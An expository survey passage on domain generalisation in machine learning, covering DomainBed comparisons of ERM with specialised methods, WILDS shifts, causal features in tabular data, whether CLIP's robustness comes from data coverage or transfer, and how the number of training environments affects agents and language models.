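Only CORAL and Mixup, at 67.1%, had a higher average than ERM, and the margins are too small to be meaningful. A different method scores highest on almost every dataset. Choosing the best alternative to ERM for each dataset after seeing all the results would still give an average of only 67.8%.

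Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ERM with the best published results on four datasets, and ERM scored higher on all four. On Office-Home, for example, it reached 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best published result. They attributed the gains to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and on Rotated MNIST to more training data. They added that rival methods might also improve with the same changes.

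Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) can match the best known methods and still perform poorly. On Terra Incognita, which uses the wildlife photographs of Beery and colleagues, both ERM and the best of the other methods misidentified more than half of the animals at a new location.

### Choosing settings without the test domain

Every method has settings that are not learned during training, including the learning rate, the weight λ of a penalty and when to stop training. In ordinary machine learning, a developer tries several values and keeps the one that does best on validation data from the same distribution as the test data, but no such data exist in domain generalisation.

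Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose a network's training settings. The simplest is to hold back part of each training domain, 20% in their experiments, as validation data. This assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains. The second is to leave out each training domain in turn and choose the settings that do best on the domains left out. This suits the assumption that all domains come from a common distribution, but each network used to choose the settings trains on one fewer domain. The third is to choose settings using data from the test domain, which they call an oracle and do not accept as a valid way to benchmark. They included it to see how much results could improve with better choices, and evaluated each network on that data only once, after training.

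| Data used to choose settings | ERM, average of all datasets (%) | ERM, Terra Incognita (%) | ERM, Colored MNIST (%) | IRM, Colored MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back part of the training domains | 67.0 | 47.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 46.2 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain (oracle) | 68.9 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Terra Incognita, better settings alone would have raised ERM's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, more than twice its distance from the best rival.

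In the Colored MNIST columns, IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points when settings are chosen on the test domain, but the advantage vanishes when they are chosen on the training domains. Ignoring colour lowers accuracy in the training domains, so choosing λ with validation data from those domains leads to a small value, which in effect switches IRM off. Other methods of this kind face the same problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete unless its inventors also specify how to choose its settings.

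*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that information about the test domain can still leak under DomainBed's standard rules, because researchers choose which range of settings to search. It recommends testing each trained model on several unseen domains instead of one.

### What the published version changed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2021 conference version of DomainBed compared fourteen algorithms using 58,000 trained models. With settings chosen on held-out training data, ERM now averaged 66.6% accuracy and CORAL 67.5%, but no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper recommends either ERM, as a safe choice, or CORAL, which had the highest average. This advice is slightly more favourable to specialised methods than the earlier version's.

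In this version, ERM no longer beat the best published result on every dataset compared. It reached 85.5% accuracy on PACS, where a newer method had reached 87.8%. ERM still led on average over four datasets, with 81.9% against 81.6%.

The paper also claims that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any of the three selection rules, but its own results contradict this. When the researchers chose settings by leaving out each training domain in turn, CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2%, a difference of 1.8 points. The gain is still small, and both methods did better when the researchers used held-back training data to choose settings instead.

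Differences of this size are hard to interpret because results vary so much between runs. MMD's average accuracy fell from 66.8% in the first version to 63.3% in the second, mostly because its accuracy on DomainNet dropped from 39.4% to 23.4%, with a standard error of 9.5 points.

Using a deeper network, a change unrelated to domains, made a larger difference than any of the algorithms. Replacing an 18-layer ResNet with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore suggested that, for networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on new domains depends mainly on accuracy on ImageNet.

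### ERM++ and better ordinary training

Teterwak and colleagues took the well-tuned baseline further with ERM++, which still minimises the average loss on pooled data but changes several details of training. They train until validation accuracy stops improving, then start again and train on all the data, including the validation set. They also begin from better pretrained weights, train the new final layer alone before adjusting the rest of the network, and average the weights over the course of training.

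With a ResNet-50 on DomainBed's five non-digit datasets, plain ERM averaged 64.2%, CORAL 64.5%, SWAD 66.9% and ERM++ 68.9%. These averages are not comparable with the earlier ones, which include the two digit datasets. Weight averaging contributed most to ERM++, which fell to 65.9% without it. Returning the held-back data to the training set added 5 points on DomainNet. The methods that came closest to ERM++ needed more computation, and one of them used 15 times as much as a shortened version of ERM++ but scored slightly lower.

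Most of this progress came from techniques that ignore which domain each example came from. Adding CORAL, which uses that information, to SWAD raised the average by only 0.4 points. Training on several domains may still matter a great deal, but domain labels have added little so far.

ERM++ also casts doubt on whether ImageNet accuracy explains success on new domains. One set of ResNet-50 weights scored 80.4% on ImageNet but led to an average of 62.3% on the DomainBed datasets, while the standard weights scored only 76.1% on ImageNet but led to 66.6%. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) found that the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, does not closely explain how well ERM does on unseen domains.

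The choice of pretrained weights matters even more for vision transformers, a newer type of image network. With ERM++ training, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet averaged 65.3% accuracy, while DINOv2, pretrained on 142 million curated images, averaged 78.6% and reached 67.4% on Terra Incognita.

Such gains may overstate how well the networks handle unseen domains. Teterwak and colleagues compared 200 images from each benchmark with LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, and found near-exact copies of 8% of the sampled images from Office-Home, 9% from PACS and 7.5% from DomainNet. They found no copies of the images from Terra Incognita, where the gain was large, so copied test images cannot explain all of the gains.

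### Shifts from real applications

Few people need a network that recognises cartoons after training only on photographs and paintings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remarked that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect some labelled ones. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with distribution shifts that come from actual uses of machine learning, such as new hospitals, countries and users.

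In the iWildCam benchmark, a model identifies 182 animal species in photographs from motion-triggered cameras. The score is macro F1, which combines the share of a model's identifications that are correct with the share of the animals it finds, and counts rare species as much as common ones. ERM scored 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras. In the Camelyon17 benchmark, a model looks for tumours in small patches of lymph node tissue. Its accuracy was 93.2% on patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new hospital, where guessing would score 50%.

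A gap like this can overstate the effect of the shift, because the new domain may be harder in itself. For example, Koh and colleagues note that models have more trouble finding individual heads of wheat in dense crops. To control for this, they trained a model on data that included the test regions and tested it on those regions. It scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for a model that had not trained on them, so most of the loss came from the shift.

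The specialised methods did little to close these gaps. At the new hospital, Group DRO scored 68.4%, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%, all below ERM, although the results varied by six to eight points between repeats. On iWildCam, CORAL scored 32.8, slightly above ERM, while Group DRO scored 23.9 and IRM 15.1. Koh and colleagues chose the settings using validation domains that differed from both the training and the test domains, so a lack of such data cannot explain these results.

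WILDS does not show how often distribution shifts cause large drops in performance in practice, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with such drops. They left out several where the drop was small, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different locations.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) tested eight methods, including empirical risk minimisation (ERM), on intensive care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. No method consistently and significantly outperformed ERM on the X-rays. Some did slightly better than ERM on the intensive care records, but only after the researchers added artificial shifts.

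### Causal features in tables of records

When applied to images, all the methods so far have to learn their own features, so a failure may only mean that they learned the wrong ones. In tabular data, the columns have names, so a researcher can select the likely causes directly. Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They studied 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with several domains. For each task, they compared models trained only on features that influence the outcome with models trained on all available features.

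In every task, the models with all the features were more accurate than the models with only causal features, both in the original domain and in the new one. The causal models also did not lose less accuracy when they moved to the new domain. These results seriously challenge the idea that causal features are the safe choice in practice. They do not refute the theory, because it concerns shifts of any size and the shifts in these datasets were evidently too small to ruin a model that relies on non-causal features. Choosing the causal features also required judgement, and a dataset may lack some important causes.

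Missing causes may explain part of the result. *When Shift Happens: Confounding Is to Blame* (2025) points to confounding, in which a hidden factor affects both the inputs and the outcome. A hidden factor can make a non-causal feature useful. In the earlier example of a table that omits local wage levels, suppose that the table includes rent, which does not cause earnings but is higher where wages are higher. A model restricted to the observed causes would use schooling but not rent. In a new region where wages are 10,000 a year higher, it would underestimate people's earnings by 10,000 on average. A model that also uses rent can make up some of the difference, because rent is the only information in the table about local wage levels.

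### Do the benchmarks hide a benefit?

Vuong and colleagues (2025) and Kostin and colleagues (2026) both acknowledged that ERM was still hard to beat on benchmarks. Defenders of the specialised methods can reply that the benchmarks are unsuited to showing a benefit. Most have only a few domains, and they mix several kinds of shift, while each method is designed for one kind.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' result on how many training domains IRM needs supports the first part of this reply. But several WILDS datasets have far more domains than PACS. The table shows scores on unseen domains for five of these datasets. The measures differ from row to row, but higher is always better.

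| Dataset and task | Training domains | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1: identify a genetic treatment from images of cells | 33 laboratory batches | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| iWildCam: identify animals | Over 200 cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Amazon: predict star ratings from reviews | 5,008 reviewers | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150: complete computer code | Over 5,300 code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
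| OGB-MolPCBA: predict properties of molecules | Over 40,000 molecular structures | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |

The three specialised methods outperform ERM in one of fifteen comparisons, so a shortage of domains is not enough to explain their poor results.

The test is imperfect because the molecule dataset averages fewer than four molecules per structure, far too few to estimate anything about a single domain. But the specialised methods also do worse on the cell images, which come in batches of about 2,500. Koh and colleagues also point out that CORAL and Group DRO were originally meant for other problems, and they hope future methods will make better use of so many domains.

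Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, offer a different defence of CORAL's penalty. The loss on an unseen domain equals the loss on the training domains plus the gap between the two. CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM on seven of nine WILDS datasets, but ERM was still more accurate on the unseen domains for seven of the nine. Sener and Koltun argue that the penalty reduced the gap as intended but made the network worse at the task overall. However, a smaller gap alone is weak evidence of success, since a model that guesses at random has no gap.

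Sener and Koltun's remedy is to reduce the penalty only as far as they can without raising the training loss. Updates may depart from the direction that ERM would take, but the permitted departure shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, so training ends close to ordinary ERM. They report significant improvements from applying this to CORAL and two other methods. They acknowledge that it makes sense only if some model does well on both the seen and the unseen domains. On Colored MNIST, where ignoring colour raises the training loss, the constraint would rule out the right solution.

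The second part of the defence, about mixed kinds of shift, is better supported. In CivilComments, a WILDS dataset, models have to recognise toxic comments and are scored on the demographic group for which they do worst. Every group appears in the training data, so this is not strictly domain generalisation, but Group DRO was designed for this problem and scored 70.0%, compared with 56.0% for ERM.

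Zhang and colleagues compared specialised domain generalisation methods with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on clinical data to which they had added a known spurious feature. The feature was a copy of the correct answer with some of the values flipped. In one version, it was right for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training domains but only 10% in the test domain. Across their artificial shifts, the specialised methods beat ERM only when the spurious feature was strongly related to the answer, and even then the gains were modest.

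The specialised methods can therefore help when the shift is strong enough and of the kind they were designed for. Developers seldom know whether this is true if they cannot see the new domain, and validation data from the training domains may lead them to choose the wrong settings, as happened with IRM on Colored MNIST. If they do know which cue will fail, they have simpler options, such as removing it from the data or collecting examples that contradict it.

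## Experiments on the breadth of pretraining data

A very large collection of web images may contain examples, such as cows on beaches, cows in snow and cartoon cows, that contradict a misleading cue even if nobody has identified it. On DomainBed, better pretraining data raised accuracy far more than any specialised algorithm did. Most research into why this happens has used one model, CLIP.

### How CLIP learns from captions

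In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP (contrastive language–image pretraining), a model trained on 400 million images from the web, each paired with the text that accompanied it. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own text and further from those of other texts.

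At each step, the networks process a batch of images and their captions. Write sᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, which is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct caption, and τ controls how strongly this probability depends on small differences in similarity. Suppose a photograph of a cow has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with each of three others, and τ is 0.05. The correct caption then gets a probability of 71%, and the loss is 0.34. If training raises its similarity to 0.35, the probability rises to 87% and the loss falls to 0.14. The full loss also includes the reverse task of matching each caption to its image.

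This kind of training needs no fixed list of classes. To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text is most similar to the image. This is *zero-shot* classification, because CLIP has not trained on labelled examples of the task.

OpenAI's announcement of *CLIP* (2021) compares the model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. The two were equally accurate on ImageNet's own test images, but their accuracy differed greatly on other test sets with the same classes.

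| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected in a similar way | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, patterns and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ObjectNet | Objects at unusual angles and in unusual places | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 2.7 | 77.1 |

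The ResNet-101 was bound to do badly on ImageNet-A, because the test consists of images that a very similar network had misclassified. CLIP probably scored higher on the renditions in ImageNet-R than on ImageNet partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes instead of 1,000. But the gains on sketches and ObjectNet were also very large, and years of work on specialised algorithms had not produced comparable gains.

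### Effective robustness

A model that does better on sketches may simply be a better model. Among networks trained on ImageNet, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet also tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted test sets. *Effective robustness*, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, corrects for this. Researchers first fit a curve β that predicts a typical ImageNet model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on ordinary data. The effective robustness of a new model f is its accuracy above that prediction:

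ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

If the ResNet-101 is typical, β predicts 25.2% on sketches for a model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP scored 60.2%, so its effective robustness on sketches is 35 percentage points. Now suppose another model scores 80% on ImageNet and 29% on sketches, exactly as β predicts. It would recognise more sketches than the ResNet-101, but its effective robustness would be zero.

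The measure can also mislead, because making a model worse can raise its effective robustness. A classifier that guesses at random, for example, loses no accuracy under a shift.

### Data, captions or training objective?

CLIP differed from ImageNet models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the wording of the texts used for classification, and the contrastive loss. It ruled out the number of images because earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a dataset changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

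To test the effect of captions, the researchers needed the same images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing website, and the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one set of models on the images with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the images with ordinary class labels. On most shifted test sets, both followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness. However, the model trained with the full text as captions scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, and an experiment with such weak models could have missed a small benefit from captions.

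The next experiment used 14.8 million captioned Flickr images, a collection on which CLIP-style training produces robust models. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone, teaching it to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same image. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11.4% of images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the whole collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet. The first network was trained without a language model, although its class labels came from the captions.

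The remaining two possible causes, the wording of the class texts and contrastive training, made little difference. In over a hundred experiments with different wordings, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, which would also happen if the model guessed more often. Models trained on ImageNet images with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

The kind of images in the training data therefore explains almost all of the gain. Captions help indirectly by letting developers train on a wide variety of images without labelling each one.

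Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to the greater diversity of its training data. But a more diverse dataset is also more likely to contain images like those in the test, and their experiments do not separate the two effects. CLIP may recognise a sketch of a cow because its training data contained sketches of cows (*coverage*), or because varied photographs taught it what cows look like so well that it could recognise a sketch without having trained on any (*transfer*). Only transfer is domain generalisation in the strict sense.

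### Training without sketches

In 2023, some of the researchers behind the next study tried to test this by removing images from CLIP's training data that closely resembled the test images. CLIP still did well, but its training data could still include other images in the same style, such as thousands of pencil sketches that weren't in the test set.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore removed the whole style. It started with about 200 million images from the LAION-400M web collection, after removing near-duplicates. An annotator sorted 19,000 of them by texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as drawings and paintings, counted as renditions. Mixed and unclear images were labelled "ambiguous". When two more annotators labelled 3,000 of the images again,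 the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

The researchers trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest of the collection. They set a strict threshold, so that about 98% of the validation images classified as natural were natural, and likewise for renditions. At this threshold, 28.40% of the collection (about 57 million images) counted as natural and 7.90% (about 16 million) as renditions. They left the remaining 63.70% as ambiguous, so 7.90% is a minimum for renditions, and a looser threshold gave 13.86%. By the strict standard, only 0.4% of ImageNet's training images were renditions. The collection the researchers had cleaned of near-copies in 2023 still contained at least 6.4% renditions.

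They then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million images. Some standard test sets of "renditions" contain photographs, so they removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets before measuring the accuracies in the table.

| Training images | Natural test images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
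| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained only on natural images, without renditions, was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample, though it was slightly more accurate on natural images. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million images. On most rendition tests, the natural-image model was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on a random sample of the same size, and more data did not close the gap.

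This is strong evidence for coverage, because the two kinds of model had the same architecture, training method and number of images. The true effect may be slightly larger, since a 98% standard allows about a million images in the "natural" set that are not clearly natural. But the study tested only one kind of shift and used much less data than OpenAI did. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger datasets because the ratio was so stable.

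The near-copies of benchmark images that *ERM++* reported are therefore only the most obvious form of contamination, and removing them does not make a domain unseen.

### Other tests of coverage

If CLIP's training made it more robust in general, it should do better under many kinds of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP has an advantage over standard ImageNet models on naturally occurring shifts, but generally none on the other tests in its benchmark. This pattern fits better with training data that already covered the natural shifts than with transfer to new ones. LAION-C, a later benchmark, tests this more directly by using distortions chosen to be absent from the web.

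Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging a measure based on the images and another based on the class names. The model tended to do worse on more distant datasets, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation was −0.61 for the class-name measure alone but only −0.10 for the image measure alone, so unfamiliar classes seem to explain much more of the result than an unfamiliar visual style.

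They also tried to make CLIP forget the styles in DomainNet, a benchmark that includes sketches, clip art and photographs. They trained CLIP's image network not to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while still training it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on the sketches and from 64.3% to 53.0% on the clip art.

Again, the result is consistent with coverage, but the model got worse at more than the styles it was meant to forget. Its average accuracy on the 33 other datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%, and training on captioned images alone accounted for 1.4 points of that drop. A model that has partly lost its ability to recognise sketches also differs from one that never had it. Training from scratch without renditions, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, gives cleaner evidence.

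### What fine-tuning adds

These results matter for DomainBed because researchers now often start from a pretrained CLIP model, fine-tune it on several domains and test it on a held-out one. CLIP's pretraining data may already have included that held-out domain. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of the final performance depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

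They first measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M. This similarity only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. The *alignment score*, which is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and of a text naming its correct class, predicted accuracy much better. They calculated this score before fine-tuning, so it measures how well pretraining had already linked the image to its label. With one recent method, accuracy was almost zero on the images with the lowest scores and close to perfect on those with the highest. Their *alignment hypothesis* is that a model will do well after fine-tuning if, and only if, this initial alignment is high.

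They used the score to split five DomainBed datasets. They discarded images below 0.15, which often had the wrong label, and images above 0.40, which often contained the class name as text. They called the images from 0.21 to 0.40 "in-pretraining" and those from 0.15 to 0.21 "out-of-pretraining". They chose 0.21 because accuracy began to rise noticeably there, but acknowledge that the choice is somewhat subjective.

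The table gives average accuracy on the five datasets. All the methods start from the same CLIP model, pretrained on LAION-400M.

| Method | Main idea | In-pretraining (%) | Out-of-pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Zero-shot classification | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| CORAL | Match features across domains | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| ERM | Pool the data | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| LP-FT | Train a new final layer before the rest | 72.0 | 47.7 |
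| SAGM | Look for flat regions of the loss | 73.2 | 46.9 |
| Attention tuning | Adjust only one type of layer | 78.4 | 51.8 |
| SWAD | Average weights over a chosen stretch of training | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MPA | Average weights after an initial period | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| VL2V-SD | Train the model to imitate a mix of CLIP's image and text outputs | 81.6 | 53.7 |
| MIRO | Keep features close to the pretrained ones | 81.7 | 52.4 |
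| MIRO + SWAD | Combine the two | 83.6 | 55.3 |
| MIRO + MPA | Combine the two | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | Keep weights and outputs close to the pretrained ones | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Upper bound | Train on the target domain as well | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Fine-tuning with ordinary ERM made the model worse overall. It lowered accuracy on the in-pretraining images from 79.0% to 71.1%, so training on a few domains evidently destroyed more useful knowledge than it added. Fine-tuning did help on the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita. The most successful methods limit how far the model moves from its pretrained state.

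Every fine-tuning method scores 24 to 29 points lower on the out-of-pretraining images, and the model without fine-tuning scores 31 points lower. The upper bound also falls by 15 points, so the drop is not entirely a failure to generalise. Teterwak and colleagues found that in the out-of-pretraining images the object is often small and its surroundings more prominent, which makes the images harder for any model.

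Comparing each method with the upper bound is more informative. CLIPood is 6.3 points below it on the in-pretraining images and 18.7 points below it on the others. Much of both gaps comes from Terra Incognita. On the remaining four datasets, the gaps are 0.4 and 7.6 points. CLIPood's gap is therefore still larger on the images that are not in-pretraining, but the difference is smaller outside wildlife photography.

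Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretrained features instead of learning new ones that generalise, but the results are a little more favourable to fine-tuning. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, CLIPood gained 9.0 points on the out-of-pretraining images and 5.7 on the in-pretraining ones. The out-of-pretraining images left more room for improvement, and CLIPood closed a third of the gap to the upper bound on them, compared with almost half on the in-pretraining images. Even so, fine-tuning on the source domains taught the model something useful about poorly aligned images in a domain it had not trained on.

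The names of the two groups can also mislead. The alignment score measures what the model learned, not what its training data contained, so a style that is rare in the data may still have a high score if the model transfers well to it. The results show that pretraining matters a great deal, but not whether it helps by covering the test domains or by improving transfer to new ones.

### New data from a familiar domain

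One apparent solution to contamination is to test a model on data created after it was trained. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) did this in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* for time-series models, which forecast sequences such as hourly temperatures or daily exchange rates. Like CLIP, the pretrained models in their study were trained on a very large collection and can handle new data without further training.

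They compared six pretrained models with four classical methods and three models that they trained on each dataset. All forecasts started on 1 January 2026, after the release of the last pretrained model. The table gives the average error (lower is better) of the best classical method and the best pretrained model. They divided each series' error by the error that a simple forecast made on that series' past data. The simple forecast repeats the value from one season earlier.

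| Data | Best classical method | Best pretrained model | Difference in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.689 | −26% |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.073 | −28% |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.620 | −17% |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.043 | −12% |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.895 | −13% |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.155 | +11% |
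| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.390 | −1% |

The pretrained models did best on Wikipedia page views, which made up most of the training data for TimesFM, Google's family of forecasting models. The 2026 page views were new, but they presumably followed patterns TimesFM had learned from earlier years. On exchange rates, no method was significantly better than any other. On electricity, a classical method ranked first, though not significantly ahead of the leading pretrained models.

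Wikipedia series might simply suit pretrained models, since page views can jump overnight when someone dies or a film comes out. To control for this, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared TimesFM with Chronos, Amazon's family of models, on the same series. TimesFM ranked an average of 0.53 places higher than Chronos on Wikipedia series and 0.09 places higher on the others. The difference was statistically significant, and the difficulty of the series cannot explain it directly, because both families forecast the same series.

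This supports the coverage explanation, but familiarity with Wikipedia data may explain only a small part of the advantage there. On weekly page views, the best Chronos model's error was 26% below that of the best classical method, and the best TimesFM model improved on Chronos by only another 3%. Chronos may also have trained on similar data, since developers disclose at most a summary of these models' training data. The evidence also comes from only one domain and mainly from one family of models.

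Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend holding out whole domains and checking those domains against what developers disclose about their training data. Using test data newer than the training data rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have trained on data of the same kind.

### What photographs teach about sketches

Transfer also has some support, mostly from the same experiments that favour coverage. The model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only on natural images recognised 17.8% of renditions, whereas guessing would score less than 1% because the test sets have hundreds of classes. A model evidently learns something about drawings from photographs. But ImageNet models also recognise some drawings, so this result does not show that a model learns more from broader photographic data. On renditions, the natural-only model's effective robustness fell well below that of models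 trained on the mixed web collection, to a level the researchers compare with that of ImageNet models.

The results were different for shifts among photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the natural-only model had as much effective robustness as a model trained on the mixed web collection. CLIP therefore does not need drawings in its training data to cope with unusual photographs. It is harder to tell whether this is transfer, because the 57 million natural images probably include many objects at odd angles and in odd places. Nobody in these studies removed such photographs and retrained the model.

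The best evidence for transfer comes from an experiment in which Mayilvahanan and colleagues added growing numbers of renditions, such as drawings, to fixed sets of natural images. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The natural images must have taught the models features that were useful for renditions, though the models needed some renditions to use those features well. Still, adding a small number of renditions raised accuracy on them more than adding a far larger number of photographs.

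Broad pretraining can therefore reduce the number of examples a model needs from a new domain, even when it still needs some. Zero-shot tests miss this benefit because they allow no examples. Learning from fewer examples is closer to how a person who knows cattle breeds learns sheep breeds after seeing a handful, although the models here had to learn a new style of picture rather than new classes.

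## Experiments on the number of training environments for agents and robots

The image experiments changed the pictures but kept the task the same, while reinforcement learning experiments can also change the available actions, their effects and the reward. An agent learns in a *training environment*, a setting with its own rules, observations, actions and reward. Researchers can vary the number of these environments and test the agent in others it has never entered.

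### Game levels and written instructions

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels, then trained agents on fixed sets of levels and tested them on new levels of the same game. Agents trained on small sets did well on those levels but poorly on new ones. Agents typically needed hundreds of training levels to cope with new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 to do equally well on both. Every level of a Procgen game has the same rules, so the experiment tested the easiest of the three kinds of generalising, the same task with new-looking inputs.

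Experiments with language models varied the tasks. In *instruction tuning*, developers fine-tune a model on many tasks, each with a written instruction such as "translate this sentence" or "decide whether this review is positive". Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) assembled more than 1,600 such tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions* and held some out for testing. Each doubling of the number of training tasks improved performance on the held-out tasks by about the same amount. Adding examples beyond a few dozen per task barely helped.

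### From 1 puzzle to 256

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same holds for language models trained by reinforcement learning. They wrote 400 environments by hand, each a program that generates problems of one type and checks the answers. The problems include sorting a list of numbers, completing a Sudoku and finding a function with a given derivative. The model has to work out each answer in text, without running any code.

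Each environment can generate unlimited problems at adjustable levels of difficulty. Difficulty matters because the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average and weakens those that score below it. If a right answer earns 1 point and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so training strengthens the 4 right attempts and weakens the other 12. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing, so problems that are much too easy or much too hard are useless for training.

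Zeng and colleagues start every environment at its easiest level and add a harder one whenever the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the current top level. They draw problems from at most the four highest levels reached. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the top level ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. All four models they trained did worse when problems came from a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment, although that range included every level the adaptive method had reached.

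To test the effect of variety, they set aside 50 randomly chosen environments and generated 50 problems from each. They then trained the same four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on sets of four sizes, each containing all the smaller ones.

| Number of environments | What the set contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplication |
| 4 | The above, plus division, sorting and a number game based on Euclid's algorithm |
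| 16 | The above, plus 12 more, including shortest paths and logical satisfiability |
| 256 | The above, plus 240 more |

All four models performed better on the 50 held-out environments with each larger training set. The training set-up was otherwise identical, so models trained on larger sets got less practice on each type of problem.

Training on one environment may well have done worst because all its multiplication problems reward the same few skills. A shortage of data cannot explain the result, since the environment never ran out of problems and made them harder as the model improved. For example, a model might learn to work through numbers digit by digit from the right. That habit helps with every multiplication problem, so a million more of them would never show that it is useless for finding a route through a network, but a single routing problem might. This fits the bound by Blanchard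 and colleagues, in which more examples per domain cannot make up for a lack of domains.

The experiment also comes unusually close to meeting the assumptions behind that bound, because the 50 test environments and the 256 training environments are random draws from one collection. The smaller sets are less informative because there is only one of each size. For example, the only environment tested as a single training environment was multiplication, and another might have transferred better.

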